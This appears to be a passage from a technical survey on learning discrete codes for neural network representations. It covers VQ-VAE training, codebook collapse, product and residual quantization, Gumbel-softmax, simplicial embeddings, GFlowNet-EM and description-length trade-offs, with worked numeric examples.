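The method compresses well even though the gradient is crude. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per color value, counting the bits for the symbols but not those for the networks. An autoencoder with continuous codes needed 4.51, and an earlier method for discrete codes needed 5.14.

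### k-means and the starting point

If the encoder stopped changing, training the codebook would amount to k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each output to its nearest entry and then moves each entry to the average of the outputs assigned to it. A VQ-VAE processes only a small batch of outputs at a time, so van den Oord and colleagues also give a version in which each entry follows a moving average of its assigned outputs. At each step, this average keeps a fraction γ of its old value and takes the rest from the new batch.

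In *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (2020), Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues proved that the moving-average update is nearly the same as the gradient step. When usage counts are constant, a moving average with fraction γ equals a gradient step with a learning rate of (1 − γ)/2. The learning rate of 0.1 above corresponds to γ = 0.8, and the moving average 0.8 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (1.4, 0.8) gives the same result, (1.08, 0.96).

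This similarity also means that a VQ-VAE can get stuck in local optima, as k-means can. Suppose four encoder outputs lie at the corners of a rectangle, (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1), and two codebook entries start at (2, 0) and (2, 1). Each entry is already the average of the two outputs nearest to it, so neither moves, and the squared errors add up to 16. Entries at (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5) would give a total of 1.

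Even in the worked example, where the pieces form ten tight groups, k-means finds the groups easily only from a suitable start. If the ten entries start as randomly chosen pieces, the chance that each group gets one is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,800. Otherwise, some group gets two or more entries and another gets none. Then k-means often stops with one entry halfway between two groups, so one symbol stands for two parts while another part has two symbols. A better way to start is k-means++, which picks the starting points one at a time and favors pieces far from those already picked. In the worked example, it would almost always put one entry in each group.

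### Single, product and residual codebooks

The choice of quantizer limits the forms that the sentences and the semantics can take. If a quantizer assigns one entry to the whole vector, each sentence has a single symbol, and the codebook is a lookup table with a row for every vector it can express. In the worked example, this quantizer would give a score close to 1 even though the data have reusable parts, because it doesn't encode those parts separately. Larger codebooks also take more data to learn. Vuong (2025), in *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning*, derives a bound in which the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the codebook's size.

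*Product quantization* cuts the vector into pieces, replaces each piece with the nearest entry in that piece's own codebook, and joins the entries end to end, so its semantics is concatenation. The number of expressible vectors is the product of the codebook sizes, while the number of stored entries is only their sum, so sixteen codebooks with ten short entries each can express all 10¹⁶ vectors with 160 stored entries. If a symbol means the same thing in every position, as in the worked example, one codebook of ten entries can serve all the pieces.

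*Residual quantization* approximates the whole vector and then corrects the approximation several times. The quantizer subtracts the nearest entry in the first codebook from the vector, approximates the remainder with an entry from a second codebook, and so on. The final approximation is the sum of the chosen entries. For (1.4, 0.8), the nearest entry in the first codebook might be (1, 1), which leaves (0.4, −0.2). If the entry chosen from the second codebook is (0.5, −0.1), the remainder shrinks to (−0.1, −0.1).

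Choosing the nearest entry from each codebook in turn can miss the best combination. Suppose the first codebook contains the numbers 0 and 6, the second contains 0 and 5, and the number to describe is 5. The nearest first entry is 6, which leaves −1, and the best second entry is then 0, for an error of 1. Choosing 0 and then 5 would have described the number exactly.

For vectors of 64 numbers and sentences of 16 symbols from a vocabulary of ten, the codebooks have these sizes, at the worked example's 8.69 bits per stored number:

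| Quantizer | Semantics | Numbers stored | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code per vector | Lookup table | 10¹⁶ × 64 | about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Residual, 16 codebooks | Sum of corrections | 16 × 10 × 64 = 10,240 | about 89,000 |
| Product, 16 codebooks | Concatenation | 16 × 10 × 4 = 640 | about 5,600 |
| Product, one shared codebook | Concatenation | 10 × 4 = 40 | about 350 |

The residual and product quantizers can all reproduce the worked example's predicted vectors with the same sentences and correction bits, but the score C is 1.41 with the shared codebook, 1.39 with 16 separate codebooks and 1.24 with the residual codebooks. To imitate concatenation, each residual entry would have to be zero in 60 of its 64 numbers, and a program that encoded the zeros in few bits would narrow the gap. But training might not find such entries, since each stage is trained only to remove as much of the remaining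 error as it can.

Product quantization needs less storage and computation because it assumes that the parts lie in separate blocks of the vector. Applying the same random rotation to every vector in the worked example would preserve the parts but spread each over all 64 numbers, so cutting the vectors into pieces would no longer separate them. Fang and colleagues prove a related result for data that lie along a single line. A single codebook with |V| entries can place them along the line, and its squared error falls at least as fast as 1/|V|². For some such lines, the error of a product quantizer with M pieces and |V| possible combinations of entries falls no faster than 1/|V|^(2/M).

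A learned encoder could undo such a rotation before quantization, and the decoder could restore it afterwards. This makes the search more flexible, but the codebook alone no longer determines the semantics, because f now consists of both the codebook and the decoder. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that their networks could make the meaning of each symbol depend on the symbols before it. A VQ-VAE with 16 symbols per vector might therefore concatenate 16 parts, or its decoder might contain a table of arbitrary combinations. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the decoder's complexity.

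### Codebook collapse

The training step above updated only one of the three entries. If the encoder's outputs then move closer to that entry, the other two may never be nearest to any output again, and so never move again. When this happens to most of the codebook, training continues with only a handful of symbols, which is called *codebook collapse*. The sentences then carry little information and the corrections grow, which pushes the compositionality score towards 1.

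A badly scaled codebook can collapse from the start of training. Łańcucki and colleagues observed that when the entries are much longer vectors than the encoder's outputs, nearly all the outputs are closest to the shortest entry. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) attribute collapse to the encoder's movement during training, because unused entries don't follow it. That can't be the whole explanation, since Fang and colleagues trained a plain codebook of 65,536 entries on the outputs of a frozen encoder, and it used only 0.2% of them, about 130.

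The share of entries in use doesn't fully measure collapse. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) compares two codebooks that both use all their entries, but in one of them a single entry receives almost all the assignments. A score for evenness is 10.00 for the balanced codebook and 1.02 for the other, close to the minimum of 1. Many researchers report *perplexity*, the number of equally common symbols that would take as many bits per symbol as the actual ones. Perplexity is more useful here because its logarithm is the average length of a symbol's code when the prior is based only on how common each symbol is.

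### Restarting unused entries

Łańcucki and colleagues treated collapse as a problem of initialization. They first trained the network without quantization, then set the codebook by running k-means++ on a random sample of the encoder's outputs. They repeated this periodically early in training so that the codebook would continue to match the outputs as the encoder changed. They also normalized the scale of the outputs and raised the codebook's learning rate tenfold.

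In a speech recognition test, a network had to identify phonemes in recordings of people reading newspaper articles. With ordinary vector quantization, the perplexity was 16 and the network got 16.9% of the phonemes wrong. With all three changes, the perplexity rose to 574 and the error rate fell to 9.8%, which was better than the 11.6% of a network without quantization. The gains were smaller for reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, with eight codebooks of 128 entries, the reconstruction loss fell from 4.679 to 4.659 bits per color value.

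Their experiment on old Dutch handwriting is the most relevant to description length, because they reported the cost of the symbols along with the cost of reconstruction. The codebook had 4,096 entries, and each symbol covered 128 pixels:

| Bits per pixel | Ordinary training | All three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.213 | 0.200 |
| Plus symbols at a fixed 12 bits each | 0.307 | 0.294 |
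| Plus symbols coded by how common they are | 0.278 | 0.288 |

The perplexity rose from 322 to 2,446, and reconstruction improved. If every symbol takes 12 bits, regardless of how many codebook entries are in use, the total description length falls. But if common symbols get shorter codes, as the definition of description length requires, the total rises, because encoding the more varied sentences adds more bits than it saves in corrections. The training method that avoided collapse therefore produced the longer description, even without counting the bits for the networks. Łańcucki and colleagues suggest that their decoder could not make full use of the extra information.

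Other researchers replace only the entries that have fallen out of use. One model for tasks such as estimating the depth of every pixel in an image replaces unused entries by splitting its most used ones in two. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) reports that without this splitting, the share of entries in use fell from 99% to 0.78%, or about 32 of 4,096. The error in the depth estimates rose by only about 5%, from 0.468 to 0.490, so good performance on a task does not rule out collapse. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026), resetting inactive entries to an average of recent encoder outputs improved the reconstruction of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection.

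### Rounding to a fixed grid

Finite scalar quantization, or FSQ, avoids dead entries by using a fixed grid instead of a learned codebook. Mentzer and colleagues reduce the encoder's output to a few numbers, usually fewer than ten, squeeze each into a fixed range and round it to one of a few levels. Four numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 1,000 combinations, which can replace a codebook of 1,024 entries. Rounding has no useful gradient either, so they also use the straight-through gradient. The grid takes almost no bits to describe, but the encoder and decoder have to compensate for its being less flexible than a learned codebook.

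On small ImageNet images, ordinary vector quantization used less than half of its codebook once the codebook had more than 2,048 entries, and it never used many more than 1,024 entries. FSQ used nearly all of its combinations when it had 16,384 and more than half when it had 65,536, and its reconstructions kept improving as the grid grew. With small codebooks, though, ordinary vector quantization gave slightly better reconstructions.

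Mentzer and colleagues also tested image generation by training a second network to produce sequences of symbols, which the decoder turned into new images. They compared these with real images using FID, which measures how much the two sets differ in the features that an image classifier computes, so lower is better. With about 1,000 symbols, FSQ scored 4.53 and vector quantization scored 4.51. In depth estimation, the error was 0.473 for FSQ and 0.468 for vector quantization. The FSQ symbols were slightly harder to predict, so for a given number of symbols, their sequences took somewhat more bits.

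### Changing how the encoder and codebook move

The straight-through gradient is the same for every output with the same nearest entry, however far the output is from that entry. *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (Fifty, Junkins and colleagues, 2024) introduces the *rotation trick*, which makes the gradient depend on the output's position. The trick treats the lookup as a rotation and rescaling that carries h onto the entry, and applies the corresponding transformation to the gradient in the backward pass. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient at h changes from (0.5, −0.2) to about (0.38, −0.28), which makes the same angle with h as the original gradient does with c₂. The symbols and the decoder's input stay the same. Depending on the gradient's direction, outputs at the edge of a region may move closer to the entry or away from it, possibly into the region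 of an unused entry.

Fifty and colleagues tested the trick in 11 training setups for reconstructing images and video. In one, the share of entries in use rose from 2% to 27%, and the FID fell from 5.0 to 1.1. In another, where the ordinary method already used the whole codebook, usage fell to 97% and the reconstruction error rose slightly, though the FID improved. They count the entries used in a single batch, so their percentages aren't comparable with those of Mentzer and colleagues, who count entries used at least once in a whole validation set. The trick can fail when the outputs or entries are close to zero, because the angle between them may then be large.

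A more accurate gradient isn't necessarily better. Fifty and colleagues also gave the encoder the exact gradient it would have had without quantization. In one comparison, this produced a worse FID (25.4) than the straight-through gradient (19.0) or the rotation trick (16.5). They suspect this is because the encoder trains as it would in an ordinary autoencoder, while the decoder still receives quantized inputs.

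SimVQ, which Zhu, Li and colleagues published in 2025, changes the codebook instead. According to *LGQ* (2026), it multiplies a fixed random matrix by one learned matrix to get the entries. Every update to the learned matrix moves all the entries, including unused ones. But entries can no longer move individually, a disadvantage that *LGQ* points out while promoting a rival method. The design also shortens the codebook's description, which its critics don't consider. A short program can generate the random matrix, so only the learned one needs storing. With 1,024 entries of 64 numbers each, that is 4,096 numbers instead of 65,536.

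*Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) tested SimVQ in a system that lets vehicles share what their sensors detect. An ordinary codebook of 1,024 entries collapsed, while SimVQ kept its entries in use and gave a better trade-off between accuracy and transmitted data than FSQ. The test measured performance on the task, not the quality of reconstruction or generation. Lu and colleagues also move the entries that aren't in use. One of their methods passes the encoder's movement on to nearby entries, and another transforms the whole codebook with a small Transformer. Both methods used nearly all their entries and reconstructed photographs of faces better than the older methods in their comparison.

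### Comparisons at equal rates

Comparisons between published systems are hard to interpret, because the systems also differ in their networks, training data and computing budgets. Fang and colleagues controlled for this by freezing one pretrained encoder and training different quantizers on its outputs. Each image had 512 symbols with 65,536 possible values. After training the quantizers, they let the decoder adapt to each one and measured the FID of reconstructed ImageNet photographs:

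| Quantizer | Entries used | Squared error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single codebook, ordinary training | 0.2% | 0.422 | 5.05 |
| Single codebook, moving averages | 65.5% | 0.217 | 0.99 |
| Single codebook, MMD VQ | 99.9% | 0.201 | 0.86 |
| Product, moving averages | 100% | 0.209 | 0.93 |
| Fixed grid, FSQ | 100% | 0.272 | 1.23 |
| Binary grid on a sphere, BSQ | 100% | 0.231 | 1.07 |

A single codebook can reproduce any product codebook, and a product codebook can reproduce any grid, so the lowest possible error of a single codebook is at most that of a product codebook, which is at most that of a grid. The experiment shows that training can now get close enough to these optima for this order to appear in practice. The two most accurate methods were MMD VQ and Wasserstein VQ, which make the codebook's entries follow the same distribution as the encoder's outputs. Both come from earlier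 papers with the same first author, among them *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026), and the comparison doesn't include SimVQ or the rotation trick. The experiment also used a frozen encoder, which removes one of the main difficulties of training a whole autoencoder.

These comparisons use the same number of bits for the symbols but don't count the bits for the codebook, which matter for compositionality. Two codebooks of 256 half-length entries each give 65,536 combinations, as many as the single codebook has entries, while storing 256 times fewer numbers. The single codebook's error was only about 4% lower than the best product quantizer's. Such a small gain in accuracy may not justify the larger codebook unless there are very many vectors to describe.

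Fang and colleagues found that squared error predicted FID almost perfectly across 13 quantizers, with a rank correlation of 0.996, while the share of entries in use predicted it much less well, at −0.54. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the codebook with the smallest possible error uses every entry, however many it has. If the codebook has more entries than the data have parts, the quantizer with the smallest error uses the extra entries to fit noise. A search for the parts of a representation therefore can't rely on full use to tell whether the codebook is the right size.

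None of these remedies was tested on recovering known parts, and the evidence on what individual symbols mean is mixed. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE with 128 symbols on speech, without information about phonemes, and then matched each symbol to its most likely phoneme. The match was right 49.3% of the time, against 7.2% for random symbols. But in a small study of images, Mentzer and colleagues found no evidence that individual symbols stood for fixed visual concepts, with either FSQ or a learned codebook. They decoded images from one symbol repeated in every position and from symbols drawn at random. The results suggested that individual symbols did not capture very abstract concepts and that the image depended on how the decoder combined them.

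## Soft relaxations and learned samplers for discrete codes

A VQ-VAE chooses one codebook entry at every training step and trains the encoder with a gradient copied from the decoder. Two other approaches avoid the copied gradient. In the first, the encoder passes on a mixture of entries during training and switches to single entries later. In the second, it keeps making discrete choices and learns from the description lengths of the sentences it tries. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest simplicial embeddings for the first approach and GFlowNets for the second, but leave the implementation to future work. Both are easier to understand after learning about an older method, Gumbel-softmax.

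### Gumbel-softmax

Suppose the encoder assigns the symbols probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on. One way to draw a symbol is to add random noise to each log π_i and take the symbol with the largest sum. If the noise is g = −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each symbol wins with exactly its own probability. The noise doesn't depend on the encoder's weights, so "take the largest" is the only step that blocks the gradient. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced this step with a softmax, which gives every symbol a weight between 0 and 1:

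$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The weights y add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how evenly they are spread. The decoder receives the average of the codebook entries, weighted by y.

Take three symbols with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose the noise comes out as 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. The sums are −0.49, −0.10 and −1.91, so symbol 2 wins this draw. With the codebook entries (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the results are:

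| Temperature | Weights | Vector for the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34, 0.36, 0.30 | (0.95, 0.36) |
| 1 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.09 | (0.72, 0.54) |
| 0.1 | 0.02, 0.98, 0.00 | (0.98, 0.98) |

Symbol 2 has the largest weight at every temperature, but the decoder receives a vector close to that symbol's entry only at 0.1. At 10, the vector is near the average of all three entries and carries little information about which symbol was chosen.

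### Bias, variance and cooling schedules

A low temperature makes the training loss more realistic but the gradient less reliable. If the winning symbol has weight y, the weight changes with the symbol's own score at a rate of y(1 − y)/τ. In the example, this rate is about 0.25 at a temperature of 1 and 0.20 at 0.1. At 0.01 it is practically zero, so the encoder would learn practically nothing from this draw. But if the noise had brought the top two symbols almost level, the rate at 0.01 would be about 25. At a low temperature, the gradient is therefore almost zero on most draws and very large on a few.

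*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) measured this trade-off in a simulation that ran for many time steps. At a temperature of 0.1, the average gradient was close to the exact one, but individual estimates varied widely. At a temperature of 1, the estimates varied little, but their average drifted further from the exact gradient with every time step. A temperature of 0.5 kept both the variation and the drift low. The drift could also matter for sentences if the encoder chooses each symbol based on the earlier ones, because errors may then accumulate from symbol to symbol.

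The usual compromise is to start at a high temperature and lower it during training. Jang and colleagues used the schedule τ = max(0.5, e^(−rt)), where t is the number of training steps and r is 0.0001 or 0.00001. The temperature reaches 0.5 after about 7,000 or 69,000 steps and stays there. Even at 0.5, the largest weight in the example is only 0.67, so the decoder never trains on fully discrete codes. The encoder can sharpen the choice further by spreading its scores more widely, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature.

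Jang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 20 symbols per image with ten options for each. They trained with soft codes and evaluated with discrete ones. The loss was 101.5 nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 110.9 for the straight-through gradient and 110.6 for an unbiased but noisy estimator that uses only the loss of each sampled code. A hybrid that passes the entry with the largest weight to the decoder, and uses the soft weights only for the gradient, had a loss of 107.8. In this test, the decoder therefore did better when trained on mixtures, even though it was evaluated on discrete codes.

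Recent work still relies on lowering the temperature carefully. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a network that learns its own discrete programming language. The network uses Gumbel-softmax instead of vector quantization for its more stable training, and the paper reports that training is reliable as long as the temperature falls gradually. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), which is about lower-variance gradient estimators, describes the same trade-off for the hybrid.

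### Simplicial embeddings

Simplicial embeddings use a softmax without adding noise. *Simplicial Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning and Downstream Classification* (Lavoie, Tsirigotis et al., 2022) splits an encoder's output into L groups of V numbers, applies a softmax to each group and joins the results. The V weights in each group add up to 1, so each group is a point on a geometric figure called a simplex.

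Elmoznino and colleagues adapt this to sentences by adding a table of word embeddings, which plays the role of the codebook. The encoder produces one chunk, h_m, for each position m in the sentence. A softmax compares the chunk with every word embedding c_k, and the decoder receives the weighted sum:

$$a_{mk} = \frac{\exp(h_m\cdot c_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h_m\cdot c_j/\tau)}, \qquad u_m = \sum_k a_{mk}\,c_k.$$

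For the chunk (1.4, 0.8) and the same three entries as before, the products h·c are 0, 2.2 and 2.8. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.04, 0.34 and 0.62, and the decoder receives (1.58, 0.34). At a temperature of 0.1, the third weight exceeds 0.99, and the decoder receives almost exactly the third entry, (2, 0). A VQ-VAE would instead choose (1, 1), the nearest entry. The product h·c favors long entries, so the two rules can disagree unless all entries have the same length.

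Every step is continuous and deterministic, so gradient descent can train the encoder and decoder together. The gradient is exact for the soft loss, which isn't the loss we want to minimize. Cooling also has limits here. Lavoie and colleagues warn that the gradient vanishes when the temperature is too low, and Elmoznino and colleagues expect numerical instability.

A low temperature also doesn't guarantee a discrete code. When Lavoie and colleagues trained at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.01, many groups ended up with two weights near 0.5. Choosing the larger one is then nearly arbitrary, and it discards half of what the decoder was using.

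### Why a mixture has no code length

A mixture of 60% of one symbol and 40% of another isn't a sequence of symbols, so it has no probability under the language, p_w, and the term −log p_w(w) in the autoencoder's loss is undefined.

Elmoznino and colleagues propose two ways around this. The first is to round each mixture to its largest symbol just before it enters the prior, and to use an approximate gradient for that step. The decoder would still receive the mixtures, so the imperfect gradient would affect only the prior's part of the loss. The second is to let the prior read mixtures and predict the next one as a distribution over words. The cost of position m could then be

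$$-\sum_k a_{mk}\log_2 p(k\,|\,u_1,\dots,u_{m-1}).$$

This formula equals the true code length when the mixture is a single symbol. Otherwise it can be far too low, because it doesn't count the information that the exact weights may carry. In the worked example, where each piece has four numbers, five entries placed far apart can surround all the pieces, as the four corners of a tetrahedron surround the points inside it. A suitable mixture of the five then reproduces any piece exactly, including its noise. The corrections seem to vanish, even though none of the five entries needs to resemble a real part. If the prior treats all ten symbols as equally likely, a symbol also seems to take at most 3.32 bits.

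Gumbel noise makes this harder, since the encoder can't fully control the weights. But the loss is still not a code length. Jang and colleagues note that their training objective is not a valid bound when the samples aren't discrete. A soft autoencoder's bits can therefore be counted only once its codes are discrete.

A third solution is to fit the prior last, as researchers usually do with a VQ-VAE. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025) trained simplicial embeddings on images, took the largest weight in each group, and then trained a generative model on the resulting sequences. Combined with a second model that turns sequences into images, it produced ImageNet-style pictures with an FID of 2.00, compared with 3.44 for an earlier system that used continuous codes. The sequences were evidently regular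 enough to learn, even though the encoder was trained without a prior.

### The loss from making soft codes hard

A decoder trained on mixtures can fail when it receives single entries. Suppose the number to describe is 1, the entries are 0 and 2, and the encoder gives each a weight of one half. The mixture is 1, so the squared error is 0. After hardening, the squared error is 1, whichever entry the encoder chooses.

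*Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, proves that for a smooth loss, the gap between the loss of the average entry and the average loss of single entries is at most proportional to the variance of the entries under the weights. In the example, the variance and the gap are both 1. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, both would fall to about 0.04. Cooling therefore closes the gap, provided that the weights concentrate on one entry.

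The measured losses range from negligible to severe:

- Lavoie and colleagues (2022) trained image encoders with 5,000 groups of 13 weights and then fitted a simple classifier to recognize 100 kinds of object. It was right 73.9% of the time with soft codes and 73.2% with hard ones. Encoders that used hard codes throughout training did worse, with 65.6% for vector quantization and 48.6% for the Gumbel-softmax hybrid. Without any such codes, the figure was 70.7%.
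- *GeoMotionGPT* (2026) uses Gumbel-softmax to turn motion data into symbols, with the hybrid's hard choice on the way to the decoder. When the decoder received soft mixtures during training instead, the reconstruction loss on validation data rose from 0.36 to 0.99, and 323 of the 512 codes went unused.

The first result offers limited reassurance about description length, because the classifier only had to recognize objects and 5,000 symbols leave room for much redundancy. At log₂ 13 bits each, the symbols take about 18,500 bits per image before a prior shortens the code. The motion tokenizer had to reconstruct its input, which is closer to what a search for sentences requires.

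After hardening, a researcher can easily repair some of the damage by refitting the decoder to the discrete sentences and then refining the sentences one at a time. In the example with five surrounding entries, though, the codes would assign pieces to the wrong groups, so refitting would start from a poor division of the data.

### GFlowNet-EM: sampling sentences by their reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and learns to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to a given reward. Hu, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models*, use one as the encoder of a discrete autoencoder. It writes a sentence symbol by symbol, taking into account the input and the symbols so far. For a vector z, the reward is

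$$R(w\,|\,z) = p_w(w)\,\mathcal{N}(z; f(w)).$$

This reward is 2^(−L), where L is the number of bits for the sentence and its corrections, so a sentence whose L is one bit larger should be sampled half as often.

If q(w|z) is the probability that the encoder writes w, and T(z) is a learned estimate of the total reward of all sentences, the loss for one sampled sentence is

$$\big(\log T(z) + \log q(w\,|\,z) - \log R(w\,|\,z)\big)^2.$$

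This is the form their loss takes when a sentence can be written in only one order. If it is zero for every sentence, q equals R/T, the desired distribution. The encoder needs only the value of the reward, so no gradient has to pass through the discrete symbols.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps. In the first, the decoder and prior stay fixed while the encoder learns to sample sentences in proportion to their current reward. In the second, the encoder samples sentences for real data, and the decoder and prior adjust to raise the rewards of those sentences. This changes the reward, so the encoder must then learn to sample in proportion to the new one. For images, Hu and colleagues switched between the steps every 400 updates.

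The encoder learns only about sentences tried during training, so it may settle on one good group of sentences and never find another. Hu and colleagues counter this by sometimes flattening the encoder's probabilities or choosing symbols uniformly at random. They also add a "sleep phase", in which the prior produces a sentence, the decoder turns it into data, and the encoder is trained to recover the sentence from that data. The correct sentence is known in this phase, but the training helps little if the decoder's output doesn't yet resemble real data.

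A small test shows the benefit of choosing symbols jointly. The data came from four clusters with four subclusters each, so two symbols described every point. The best choice of one symbol depended on the other. An encoder that chose them independently reached an average log-likelihood of −7.26 per point. GFlowNet-EM reached −5.77, an exact calculation reached −5.79, and the true cluster positions gave −5.62.

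### From sampling to the shortest description

Sampling in proportion to reward doesn't minimize description length. Suppose the best sentence for a vector takes 180 bits, including corrections, and 1,000 others take 185 bits each. Each of the others is 1/32 as likely as the best one, but together they are 31 times as likely. The encoder finds the best sentence in 3% of draws, and the average length is 184.8 bits.

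*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) restates an equivalence that explains this behavior: training a GFlowNet amounts to reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness. The encoder minimizes the average description length minus its own entropy. Always writing the best sentence scores 180 bits, while spreading out over all 1,001 sentences scores about 175, so training favors spreading out. However, the encoder's entropy does not shorten a program that prints Z.

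Elmoznino and colleagues therefore propose to sharpen the reward during training by raising it to a growing power. In this example, squaring the reward makes the best sentence 51% likely, and raising it to the fourth power makes it 99.9% likely. But as the power grows, fewer sentences have an appreciable reward, so the encoder may never find them. A decoder that learns its own standard deviation already sharpens the reward somewhat. With the right table in the worked example, a wrong symbol typically adds about 6 bits when the predicted standard deviation is 1, and more than 50,000 bits when it is 0.01.

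A simpler remedy is to sample many sentences at the end of training and keep the shortest, since the length of each is easy to calculate. With 100 draws, the chance of finding the 180-bit sentence is 96%. But the decoder will have trained on typical sentences instead of the best ones and may need refitting.

### GFlowNet-EM against the VQ-VAE

Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST digits. Each image had 16 symbols in a 4 × 4 grid, and each codebook entry was a single number. The scores are the negative log-likelihood of test images in nats, so lower is better, with averages and standard deviations over five runs:

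| Method | 4 symbols | 8 symbols | 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE | 86.36 ± 0.14 | 80.84 ± 0.39 | 82.96 ± 0.38 |
| GFlowNet-EM | 74.18 ± 0.41 | 70.74 ± 0.99 | 70.67 ± 0.72 |
| With greedy decoder training | 76.22 ± 0.58 | 72.03 ± 0.98 | 72.69 ± 1.56 |
| With greedy training and a learned prior | 78.59 ± 1.48 | 70.84 ± 1.06 | 71.69 ± 1.90 |

In greedy training, the decoder receives the encoder's most probable choices instead of random samples. This speeds up training but biases it, and the scores get slightly worse. The last row matters most for description length because its prior trains together with the decoder. This learned prior also produced reasonable new digits, while a uniform prior did not.

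With ten symbols, plain GFlowNet-EM beats the baseline by about 12 nats, or 18 bits, per image. This large margin may overstate the saving in description length, because the likelihood adds up the probabilities of all sentences that could have produced an image, while a description has to encode one particular sentence. The baseline was also a plain VQ-VAE on a tiny problem, and its score got worse with codebooks of more than ten entries, which suggests that it wasn't training well.

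### Choosing between the methods

| | Gumbel-softmax | Simplicial embeddings | GFlowNet-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's gradient | Biased when warm, noisy when cold | Exact, but for the soft loss | From sampled rewards, none from the decoder |
| Exploration | Random noise in every draw | None | Random sampling and a sleep phase |
| Encoder passes per sentence | One | One | One per symbol |
| Final step | Harden the codes | Harden the codes | Sharpen the reward |

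Simplicial embeddings take the least work of the three methods. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) compares them to an activation function, since they need no extra loss and little extra computation. But they use no randomness, so only the gradient can correct an encoder that starts to favor the wrong symbols. GFlowNet-EM searches more widely but takes longer, because it generates symbols one at a time and alternates between two kinds of training. Researchers are still trying to reduce this time, and *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists attempts to shape the reward, improve the loss and shorten the sequence of steps. There appears to be no published comparison of all three on the same data.

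### Use on trained networks

Gumbel-softmax has the clearest record on vectors from trained networks. *Compressing Word Embeddings via Deep Compositional Code Learning* (Shu and Nakayama, 2017) used it to compress the word vectors of language systems, including a trained translation network. An autoencoder described each word by a short sequence of symbols, and its decoder added up one codebook entry per symbol. Ideally, "dog" and "dogs" would share most of their symbols. The temperature stayed at 1, and the soft codes were made discrete at the end. *Compressing Transformer-Based Semantic Parsing Models using Compositional Code Embeddings* (2020) applied the same method to variants of the language model BERT and shrank their word-vector tables by more than 95%.

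These tables are a network's first layer, before it combines any words. The example for deeper activations, *REAL* (2025), uses hard vector quantization. It trains a vector-quantized autoencoder on the outputs of individual attention heads in language models and obtains a sequence of symbols for each output. Lavoie and colleagues (2025) started from DINOv2, a pretrained image network, but continued to train it, so the symbols describe the altered network. Hu and colleagues tested GFlowNet-EM on images, sentences and synthetic points, and nobody seems to have applied it to a trained network's activations.

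Shu and Nakayama come closest to measuring a description length, since they count both the codes and the codebooks. For 75,000 words with 300 numbers each, the original table takes 720 million bits. With 32 symbols per word and 16 options per symbol, the codes take 9.6 million bits and the codebooks 4.9 million, a reduction of 98%. Shu and Nakayama report that compression of this order did not hurt accuracy in classifying film reviews. They needed no correction bits because the classifier tolerates small errors. Without corrections, C would be about 2.95. One correction bit per number would add 22.5 million bits and lower C to 1.35, and restoring full 32-bit precision would probably take many more bits.

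## Learned tokenizers: deciding how many parts to use

Shu and Nakayama gave every word vector the same number of symbols, and most of the other methods so far also use fixed-length sentences. That suits the worked example, where every vector has 16 parts. But a network's response to an empty sky may well have fewer parts than its response to a crowded street, and a fixed length is then either too long for the first response or too short for the second. In the definition by Elmoznino and colleagues, M is only an upper limit on sentence length, so a search for the shortest description must also find the right length for each sentence.

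### When another symbol is worth its bits

Another symbol is worth adding if it saves more correction bits than it takes to encode. In the worked example, a symbol takes 3.32 bits and reduces the bits needed for each of its four numbers from 8.69 to 2.02, saving about 27 bits in total. A symbol for the sign of the noise would take more bits than it saves, as in the earlier example, so the sentence should end without it.

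The saving has a simple formula if the semantics adjusts its predicted standard deviation to the size of the errors. A symbol that lowers the mean squared error of a vector's D numbers from E₁ to E₂ saves

$$\frac{D}{2}\,\log_2\frac{E_1}{E_2}\ \text{bits}.$$

Suppose that two vectors have 64 numbers each, that every symbol takes 10 bits, and that the errors fall as follows:

| Symbols | Error, simple vector | Bits saved by the last symbol | Error, complex vector | Bits saved by the last symbol |
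|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 0.10 | 106 | 0.60 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.36 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 3 | 0.22 | 23 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.20 | 4 |

The simple vector should get one symbol and the complex vector should get three. Giving each vector two symbols would also use four symbols but take 18 more correction bits. The program also has to record where each sentence ends. If sentences of one and three symbols are equally common, that takes 1 bit per sentence, so the net saving for the pair is about 16 bits.

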